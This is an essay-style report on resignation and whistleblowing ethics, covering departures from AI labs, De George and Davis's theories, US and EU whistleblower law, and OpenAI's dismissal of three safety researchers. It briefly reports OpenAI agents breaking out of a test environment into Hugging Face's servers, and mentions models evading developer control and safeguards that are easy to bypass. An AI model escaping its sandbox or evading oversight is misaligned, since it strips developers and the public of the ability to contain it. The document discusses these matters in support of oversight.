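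Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind that month over its military work. Kirsch had first objected in public. In April he called himself "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. When he left, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified uses. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) adds that he also considered Google's ability to develop superintelligence safely inadequate.

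Liguori told the BBC that the company's push into military AI made her ashamed to work there. In a letter quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, she said she no longer believed its technology would have a net positive impact on society. According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gives staff channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. Some current and former employees told the BBC they still feared that speaking publicly would hurt their careers.

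The argument for a duty to resign applies most directly to Coxon, who worked on making models more capable and believed that the race to do so endangered everyone. It applies least directly to Liguori, who worked on routing electricity through power grids, according to HR NEWS. She objected that she could not in good faith present AI as a benefit to humanity while working for a company she considered complicit in genocide in Gaza, but she did not claim that her own work helped any army. Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Liguori's reason is closer to Hill's idea of dissociating oneself from a group than to ending one's own contribution to harm.

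Sharma and Robinson had the strongest case for staying, because their jobs were to make the systems safer or to report on how safe they were. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have "stayed and fought", but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. On Dobel's account, being ineffective in this way is a good reason to resign. But resigning also leaves OpenAI's safety reports to someone who may be less critical.

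The people who left differed a good deal in how much they told outsiders. Sharma's letter revealed almost nothing about Anthropic, and Hitzig's essay was mainly an argument about a policy that everyone could see. Robinson was more specific, saying that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. Kirsch said Google seemed to have little ability to monitor how the Pentagon used its models. Liguori was sure that armed forces had used Google's Gemini models in war, but admitted she had no exact list of the uses.

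The most striking disclosures after Coxon's resignation came from two people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. They could have said this without anyone resigning, but Coxon's posts seem to have prompted them.

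It is hard to find a company decision that any of these six people changed. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the companies had begun pausing some of their work before he left. Google kept its Pentagon contract although at least four employees had resigned over it. One of them, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, risked less by leaving because he also had a tenured university post in Austria. Resignations that happen close together may also be unrelated. O'Callahan left Google a few weeks after Coxon's announcement, but said that the timing was a coincidence and that he had chosen the date because he was going backpacking.

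The effects of resigning may be easier to see in individual colleagues. Liguori had thought of leaving DeepMind much earlier, while on maternity leave. She changed her mind because of a colleague who was resigning on ethical grounds and put her in touch with people organising a union there. She went back to work, and in February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the office.

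## When a participant must tell outsiders

Ana could resign over patient safety, and say so publicly, without any patient learning exactly what is wrong with the pump. Business ethicists have long argued about whether someone in her position must also reveal what she knows. In the two dominant theories, Richard De George based the duty on preventing harm and Michael Davis based it on avoiding complicity.

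### Preventing harm

De George's conditions, as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* restates them, are roughly:

1. The organisation to which the employee belongs will do serious and considerable harm to the public through its product or policy.
2. She has told her immediate superior about the threat and her objection to it, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
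3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good grounds for thinking that going public will probably avert the harm, and that the cost of doing so is reasonable.

De George held that an employee may blow the whistle if she meets conditions 1 to 3, and must do so if she meets all five.

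The pump will injure about ten people. Ana has the test report, and her managers have rejected her memo twice, but she has not yet gone to the board. If the overdoses are spread evenly over 20 months, waiting four months for the next board meeting would mean about two more injured patients, so she could reasonably skip the board. Whether she must then go to the regulator depends on whether it is likely to act.

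Oddly, De George permits disclosure by someone who has neither convincing evidence nor much hope of success. If nobody is likely to believe Ana, going public might damage the firm and protect no one. The permission makes more sense when she has good evidence but little chance of success, since she may then decide for herself whether to take the risk.

### Three paradoxes and a shuttle launch

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that De George's theory fits badly in three ways with what we know about actual whistleblowers.

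The **paradox of burden** starts from the common view that people must prevent harm to strangers when they can do so with little sacrifice, as when someone on a riverbank can throw a rope to a drowning man. Whistleblowing rarely meets that condition. Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about its products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, the company's lawyers then hounded him and his family, costing the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the duty applies only when the sacrifice is small, most of the people who felt they had to speak had no duty to do so.

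The **paradox of missing harm** is that some whistleblowers reveal serious wrongs that don't harm anyone in the ordinary sense. If a firm secretly reads its customers' messages and does nothing with them, the customers have a strong complaint but may struggle to say how it harmed them.

The **paradox of failure** is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal, often because it has already happened. An employee who knows this has little reason to expect success, so she would rarely meet condition 5.

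Davis tested his argument on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning, because cold weather could make the rubber seals in the boosters' joints fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

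Boisjoly blew the whistle afterwards, during a presidential commission's investigation, as he describes in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. The company's lawyers told the engineers to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing, but he ignored them. A few days after his first hearing, he handed a commission member a packet of his memos. In public testimony, he contradicted his general manager's claim that the engineers had been divided about the launch. The president of his division, who had already ordered staff to keep him away from NASA, later rebuked him for airing the company's problems in public. Boisjoly went on sick leave that July and did not return. Thiokol's executives denied punishing anyone, but the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* found this hard to believe.

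Boisjoly testified after the crew had died, but he could still prevent a false record of why the launch had gone ahead. Davis accepted that falsifying a record is harmful in a sense, but thought that using "harm" this broadly makes it mean little more than "moral wrong".

### Avoiding complicity

Davis proposed that a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when:

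1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she is a voluntary member of it;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. she believes that her work will contribute more or less directly to the wrong if she does not reveal what she knows;
5. she is justified in both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

These conditions don't depend on how likely she is to succeed or how much she will suffer for speaking. She also doesn't have to work her way up the hierarchy first, although objecting internally may remove the need to tell outsiders. If Ana's memo had persuaded the managers to fix the pump, her work would no longer contribute to a wrong.

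This theory fits Boisjoly well. He had spent hours explaining the joints to managers, and later realised that they were using his explanations to appear knowledgeable in front of the commission. His work was becoming part of a misleading story, and he could prevent that by correcting the story. He is a less clear example of unauthorised disclosure, since the commission had asked him to testify, but he disclosed much more than the company's lawyers wanted.

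In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defended the older view, arguing that Davis's paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the theory or misreadings of famous cases, including *Challenger*.

De George's words support Kline on burden. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2017) quotes a passage in which De George thought it plausible that we must "prevent great harm to a great many others, even at considerable expense to ourselves". He therefore did not limit the duty to rescues that involve little sacrifice. It is less clear whether ten injured patients count as "a great many".

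Boisjoly's account also gives some support to Kline's view on missing harm. Boisjoly says he wanted the whole truth told so that the shuttle programme could go ahead with "proper corrective measures". NASA was going to fly other crews on redesigned boosters, so a false explanation of the accident could have led to more deaths. The firm that reads its customers' messages is a better example for Davis, because those customers face no impending injury.

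The paradox of failure depends a good deal on how we read "probably". Suppose the regulator has a 30% chance of stopping the pump before anyone uses it. Ana can't say that her disclosure will probably work, but on average it would prevent three serious injuries, or $3 million of harm if each is valued at $1 million. It would be strange to excuse her because 30% is less than half. De George's theory is more plausible if condition 5 requires a good enough chance of success, given the harm and the burden of trying.

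Kline's main criticism of Davis is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers, even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, lose its shareholders money and put its staff out of work. The public presumably accepts this harm because it wants protection, and cares much less about whether the whistleblower avoids complicity. But Ana may have a different reason for speaking than the public has for protecting her. Similarly, a borrower ought to repay a loan because she promised to, while legislators enforce loans mainly because lending is useful.

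A more serious limitation of Davis's theory is that it leaves out people like the accountant at Ana's firm, who has read the test report but does no work on the pump. De George's theory covers him if he has the evidence and some chance of being heard. Most people would say that the accountant should speak up and that Ana has an even stronger reason to. We can accept both judgements by accepting both theories, because the duty to disclose can have more than one source.

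### After the last day

Davis's theory applies only to voluntary members, so read literally, it ends Ana's duty to tell outsiders when she resigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find this restriction counterintuitive. The restriction implies that Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after it fired him, was not really a whistleblower.

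The restriction would also let Ana's managers end her duty by dismissing her. If they heard that she was meeting the regulator at noon, they could dismiss her at eleven, and she would no longer have the duty even though the same patients would still be wearing the same pump.

Davis's own reason for the duty supports a different answer. Ana must speak because her work will otherwise contribute to the injuries, and her code will keep contributing whether or not she still works at the firm. By contrast, a clerk who processed the firm's orders stops contributing to new sales when he leaves. It seems better to drop the membership condition and say that the duty lasts as long as work a person did voluntarily still contributes to the wrong.

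This revision exposes a problem in the theory. If Ana tells the regulator and it does nothing, her code will keep overdosing patients, so she has not stopped contributing. If disclosure matters only because it might stop the injuries, Davis's duty depends on the odds of success just as De George's does, and the paradox of failure returns. Alternatively, someone who can't take back her contribution owes a warning to the people it endangers, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Model Penal Code similarly treats an accomplice who warns the police in time. The second answer is probably better, though it makes the duty less about avoiding complicity than Davis intended.

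De George also wrote about the organisation the whistleblower belongs to, but preventing harm doesn't depend on belonging to it. Ana can protect as many patients after leaving as before, and the firm can no longer fire her. But her evidence may be worse, since she had to leave her documents behind and can't easily find out whether anyone has fixed the fault.

Out-of-date knowledge is a bigger problem with AI systems, because their developers change them often. Suppose Mei trained a chatbot that is still in use. Before she left the company, a test showed that it gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation in a million, and the company hid this from users. With 5 million conversations a day, about five users a day get such advice, and Mei's work contributes to each case. But the company may have retrained the chatbot several times since she left. A few tests of her own won't show whether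 the problem remains, because she would need about a million conversations to expect to see one failure. She could ask a former colleague, or report the result with its date and let someone with better access check it.

If the fault is still there, Mei has a stronger practical reason to speak than Ana. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon, whereas Ana's firm would have to recall pumps from tens of thousands of homes. But if the company has released copies for anyone to download, nobody can recall them all, and a warning to users may be the best Mei can achieve.

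Suppose instead that the company has replaced Mei's chatbot with one that other people trained partly on her chatbot's answers, and that the new one gives the same bad advice. It is unclear whether Mei still contributes. On De George's theory, she doesn't need to resolve this before acting, because knowing something that could protect users is reason enough to act.

### Disclosure as part of the job

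De George and Davis both treat whistleblowing as something a person does when an organisation has gone badly wrong. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish this kind of view, which sees whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, from the view that it is an ordinary duty of people who hold positions in an organisation.

Jing (2023), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains the reasoning behind the second view. An organisation consists of connected roles, and it works properly only if the people in them use their powers for the purposes set by the rules. When the head of testing at Ana's firm hides a result, the sales staff mislead doctors without knowing it, so his misconduct spoils their work too. By reporting him, Ana holds him to account and gives the firm a chance to correct itself. Her duty to report him comes from her position, so it doesn't require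 that she contributed to the wrong or that anyone will be hurt.

This would make reporting much more routine. Ana would report a missing safety check the way she would report a bug. However, much of this reporting would go to people inside the firm, and so would count as voice in this report. An account of how colleagues answer to one another is less helpful for deciding when to go to a newspaper.

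Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, responds to a related theory of political corruption by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. He objects that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and not become a common way of holding people to account. He also thinks they pay too little attention to rank, since junior staff have less power to resist unjust practices and therefore less responsibility. On this view, Dev the trainee would owe less than the deputy to the head of testing.

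Santoro's objection is persuasive about disclosure to outsiders. If staff took every suspicion to the press, managers would stop writing their worries down, and the next dangerous fault would be harder to prove. The objection is less persuasive about reports inside the firm, which do little damage if they are mistaken. Ceva and Bocchiola allow for this distinction, because they think the two views work best together.

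Jing objects that the theory assumes an organisation that is already fairly open. If an organisation depends on secrecy and does wrong systematically, reporting a colleague won't lead it to correct itself. Ana has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the people she would report to hid the test result.

Employers usually expect confidentiality to outlast employment, even though a duty that comes from a job would naturally end with it. It would be odd if only the duties that protect the firm survived.

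### Promises, colleagues and dangerous details

Ana probably signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. In *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) reports a broad consensus that unauthorised disclosure is wrong, partly because it breaks a promise, unless something outweighs that wrong. He says the most common argument against disclosing state secrets is that a leaker takes a decision that belongs to elected officials, and so gives herself a greater say than other citizens. Delmas (2015) called this political vigilantism. The argument hardly applies to Ana, since no voter authorised her managers to hide the result.

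In *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, Eslami (2023) rejects the presumption that whistleblowing is wrong. He argues that we could just as easily presume it is right, and that this would also be a mistake. That seems sensible, because so much depends on what the whistleblower reveals. Ana's promise gives her a real reason not to publish the firm's designs, but almost no reason to hide a danger from the patients who face it, because they never agreed to the promise and may be injured if she keeps it.

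Fairness to colleagues is harder to dismiss. Suppose the scandal closes the firm and its 200 employees lose $30,000 each before they find other work, a total of $6 million. If Ana speaks after the firm has sold 40,000 pumps, she prevents only the six injuries from later sales, and the losses and benefits are about equal. But this comparison is too generous to the firm, since nobody is entitled to wages that depend on hiding the fault. Ana does owe her colleagues accuracy. Many of them never saw the test result, so she should not let readers think that everybody knew. She also doesn't need to name a junior tester if the report makes sense without him.

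Some information is dangerous to publish. Suppose Ana has also found a sequence of radio commands that makes any nearby pump deliver its whole supply of insulin. Publishing the sequence would warn patients, but it would also show a murderer how to kill one. Even announcing that the weakness exists would prompt some people to look for it. Security researchers who find such weaknesses often tell the maker privately, set a deadline for a fix, and publish only afterwards. Ana could do much the same through the regulator, although a deadline is less useful if nobody can update the pumps remotely.

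Similar cases arise with AI. Someone may know that a chatbot's safeguards against helping to make weapons are easy to get around. Warning others is important, but they should share the phrases that work only with people who can fix the safeguards.

Boot's proposed legal defence for people who leak state secrets is a useful guide. It fully protects a leaker only if the disclosure serves the public interest, is a last resort, and does as little harm as possible. A leaker who fails the public-interest test gets no defence, while one who fails either of the others might get a lighter sentence. Bellaby's criteria for intelligence staff are similar, but also require that the information go to the right audience for the harm in question. Under either set of criteria, Ana could have been right to reveal the radio weakness but wrong to print the commands.

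### Regulator, evaluator or newspaper

U4, an anti-corruption research centre, distinguishes between reports made inside an organisation, to a regulator or other authority, and to the media. For AI companies, a useful fourth category is reports to independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test systems for dangerous behaviour. The law may treat these recipients very differently, and they also differ in what they can do with the information.

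A regulator can usually demand documents, order a recall and keep the radio commands secret, so it is the obvious first choice for Ana unless it is slow, lacks expertise or is too friendly with the firm. An employee of an AI company may find that no regulator has the power to act on the danger that worries her.

An independent evaluator may understand the evidence better than a regulator and be able to repeat the test, which helps if the company says that the employee misread the results. But the evaluator probably can't order the company to do anything. It may also need the company's permission to test its systems, which would give it a reason to avoid a quarrel. Before giving an evaluator anything, an employee could sensibly ask what it is free to publish.

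A newspaper story can reach patients and embarrass a regulator into acting, but it is the hardest disclosure to take back, and a careless story about insulin pumps could injure people. Suppose 40,000 patients are wearing the pump and 1 in 100 takes it off in alarm without another source of insulin. If 1 in 100 of those 400 becomes seriously ill, the story would hurt four patients, about as many as the fault would hurt among those already using the pump.

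So Ana has good reason to go to the regulator before the press. If the regulator does nothing while patients are being overdosed, she should take the story to a newspaper and ask it to have a doctor check it, so that patients learn how to switch safely to another source of insulin.

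## Disclosure by staff of AI companies: law, contracts and retaliation

Ana can report to a regulator that can order a recall, and her firm is probably breaking the law by hiding the test result. Someone who finds a comparable danger at a frontier AI developer may have neither advantage. What they can safely reveal depends on their contract, where they work and whether their employer has broken a rule.

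### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI found that they could lose vested equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. This restricted them more than a duty of confidentiality, which would still let an engineer use public information to argue that her former employer is reckless. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

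Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and released most former staff from their promises. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, such a large threat can work without being carried out.

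In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This last request resembles Boot's condition that disclosure should be a last resort.

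A California State Assembly analysis of a 2024 AI bill quoted the letter's complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but in September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which grants part of what the signers wanted.

### What the laws cover

The main laws and bills differ most in how they treat conduct that is dangerous but legal:

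| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | Dangerous but lawful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks only |
| California, general law | In force | All employees | Not covered |
| New York, general law | In force | Current and former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to the public |
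| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Probably as in SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force | Employees, contractors, leavers, applicants | Mostly not covered |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to the public |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or punish them for reporting it. They need only have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They may tell the state attorney general,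 a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
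- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Everyone else at the company relies on California's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 makes that law more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A payroll clerk who learned that her employer had lied about such a risk would therefore be protected if she reported it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the first time that employees can safely correct their companies' statements on these subjects, though only by reporting to the authorities.

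A dismissed employee is also in a fairly good position in court. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A suit for damages is a much bigger threat to the company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. SB 53 counts a company as large if its annual revenue is over $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.002% of a large company's annual revenue.

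The California Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators, or an employee who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and show the reports to directors every quarter. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report.

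The final version of New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), would have protected staff who reported serious dangers. New York's AI employees instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. They have two years to sue and can ask for a jury and punitive damages, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*.

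Illinois's new law defines covered employees in almost the same words as California's SB 53. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's approach. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has broken the new rules.

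In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Unlike SB 53, the directive protects relatives who might suffer because of a report, which would be useful in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. It also protects an employee who goes to the press if she told the authorities and they took no appropriate action within a set time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The directive covers breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger could be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco would probably still have to rely on American law.

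### Dangerous but lawful

Mei's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to about five users a day, or about 1,800 a year. If 1 in 20 of them comes to serious harm, the chatbot injures about 90 people a year. This exceeds California's threshold of 50, but SB 53 doesn't cover the danger because the injuries happen one at a time, not in a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of behaviour on the list. California's general law would help Mei only if the company broke some other law by hiding the danger.

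In New York, Mei would have a much better claim. A fault with a known failure rate seems substantial and specific, and the Institute for Law & AI says that the state's law covers significant harm to even one person. So whether she can safely make the same report may depend on which state she worked in.

Sayidali and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government, because she could not have pointed to a rule that the company had already broken.

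A wider law would also protect some mistaken warnings, but these do little damage if they go to an official who can check them privately.

### Federal bills and the future of state law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close most of this gap by protecting people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November.

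In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still arguing over the bill's contents in early December. If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Congress could also take protections away, since SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts (overrides) it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, but *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many critics questioned its legal basis. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override in June.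 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had produced with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

The effect on employees would depend on the wording. A clause aimed at state AI laws could remove SB 53's special protection for covered employees, but would probably leave California's and New York's general whistleblower laws alone, because those apply to every employer. Even so, the general laws might become less useful, because employees could have far fewer violations of state law to report. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted would, as Wiblin describes it, stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

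### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in simultaneous meetings. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

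OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns but did not say what the breach was.

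A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was the leaker. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

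Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and all three researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak wrote that managers objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni said managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
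- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message. OpenAI later said that it had no problem with the access itself.

In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed, which makes it harder to argue that it fired them for holding these opinions, though a company can agree with recommendations and still dislike the people who keep pressing for them.

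Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or who spoke to The Information. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that a company with good reasons may be unable to publish them, but thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* says he was reportedly fired over an alleged leak. The similarity between the two cases is some evidence for the researchers' version, but OpenAI would presumably have said much the same about people who really had leaked.

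The three say they were not whistleblowers, because they believed they had permission for everything they told outsiders. SB 53 might protect the warnings they gave their managers, if those concerned a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't protect conversations with METR, which is not a public authority. If Korbak sued and showed that his warnings probably contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The public might then learn what he was accused of doing, though it might not if his contract requires private arbitration.

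### Evaluators inside the company

Korbak's role in the Hugging Face investigation was part of a new way of telling outsiders about danger. That autumn, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for certain categories, such as model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems.

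An employee whose managers ignored a worrying test result used to have to keep quiet, report to an authority that might not understand the problem, or break her contract by leaking to a journalist. If an independent evaluator works inside the company, she may talk to the evaluator without breaking any promise, and the evaluator can look at the logs. Suppose ten engineers each suspect that their company has hidden a dangerous result, and eight of them have misread the data. If all ten went to the press, most of the stories would be wrong. An evaluator with good access might clear up the eight mistakes within days and pursue the two real problems.

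Leaking is therefore harder to justify at a company where such a channel works. Whether it works depends on what evaluators can see and publish. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from the pilot. At Anthropic, an employee who thinks a new design will make the model impossible to monitor may be unable to explain why, because she isn't allowed to discuss designs. The rule has a good commercial reason, since designs are valuable and easy to leak, but it covers the subject that worried Balesni.

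The dismissals may also discourage people from using the channel. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. OpenAI has said it remains committed to admitting assessors. Employees would have more reason to believe this if the company wrote down what they may tell an evaluator and promised not to punish anyone who follows those rules. An evaluator who hears the same concern from several people could also raise it without identifying them.

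### How often do employers retaliate?

The best-known figures on whistleblowing come from corporate fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds whose exposure could be traced to someone outside management, employees exposed about 17%, more than auditors or the main securities regulator did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

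That figure probably overstates the danger of an ordinary report. It rests on a few dozen people at most, all of whom exposed large and often ruinous frauds. An engineer who tells her manager about a fault and sees it fixed would not appear in such a sample. Surveys of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board in 1992 and 2010 found a lower rate. About a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. This figure is also an imperfect guide to AI companies, because federal employees have stronger legal protection than most private ones, and some may have mistaken an ordinary setback for revenge.

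Dyck and colleagues also found that financial incentives affect whether employees expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The federal AI bill offers no such reward. Staff at AI companies have a strong incentive to keep quiet, because much of their wealth may be equity in the company they would be accusing.

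There seems to be no comparable rate of retaliation for AI companies, only accounts of individual disputes. Besides the researchers' dismissals, Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

Public criticism alone seems less dangerous than these cases suggest. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the statement on pacing AI research, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing it. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The greater risk may come from sharing details with outsiders, and those details are what outsiders most need to check an employee's warning.

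## Apology, compensation and giving up gains

Suppose the pump has injured ten patients, who now know about the overdose fault. They will probably want money and an honest account of what happened. Ana can offer some of both, but she was one of 200 employees, and it isn't obvious how much of the repair she owes.

### What an apology does

The psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, whose account Peck and Feder adopt, thought a good apology identifies the victim, describes the wrong accurately, recognises the harm, and accepts responsibility for breaking a moral rule that both sides share. "I wrote the dosing code, I read the test result in March, and I didn't warn you" meets these criteria much better than "I'm sorry you had trouble with your pump", which meets almost none of them.

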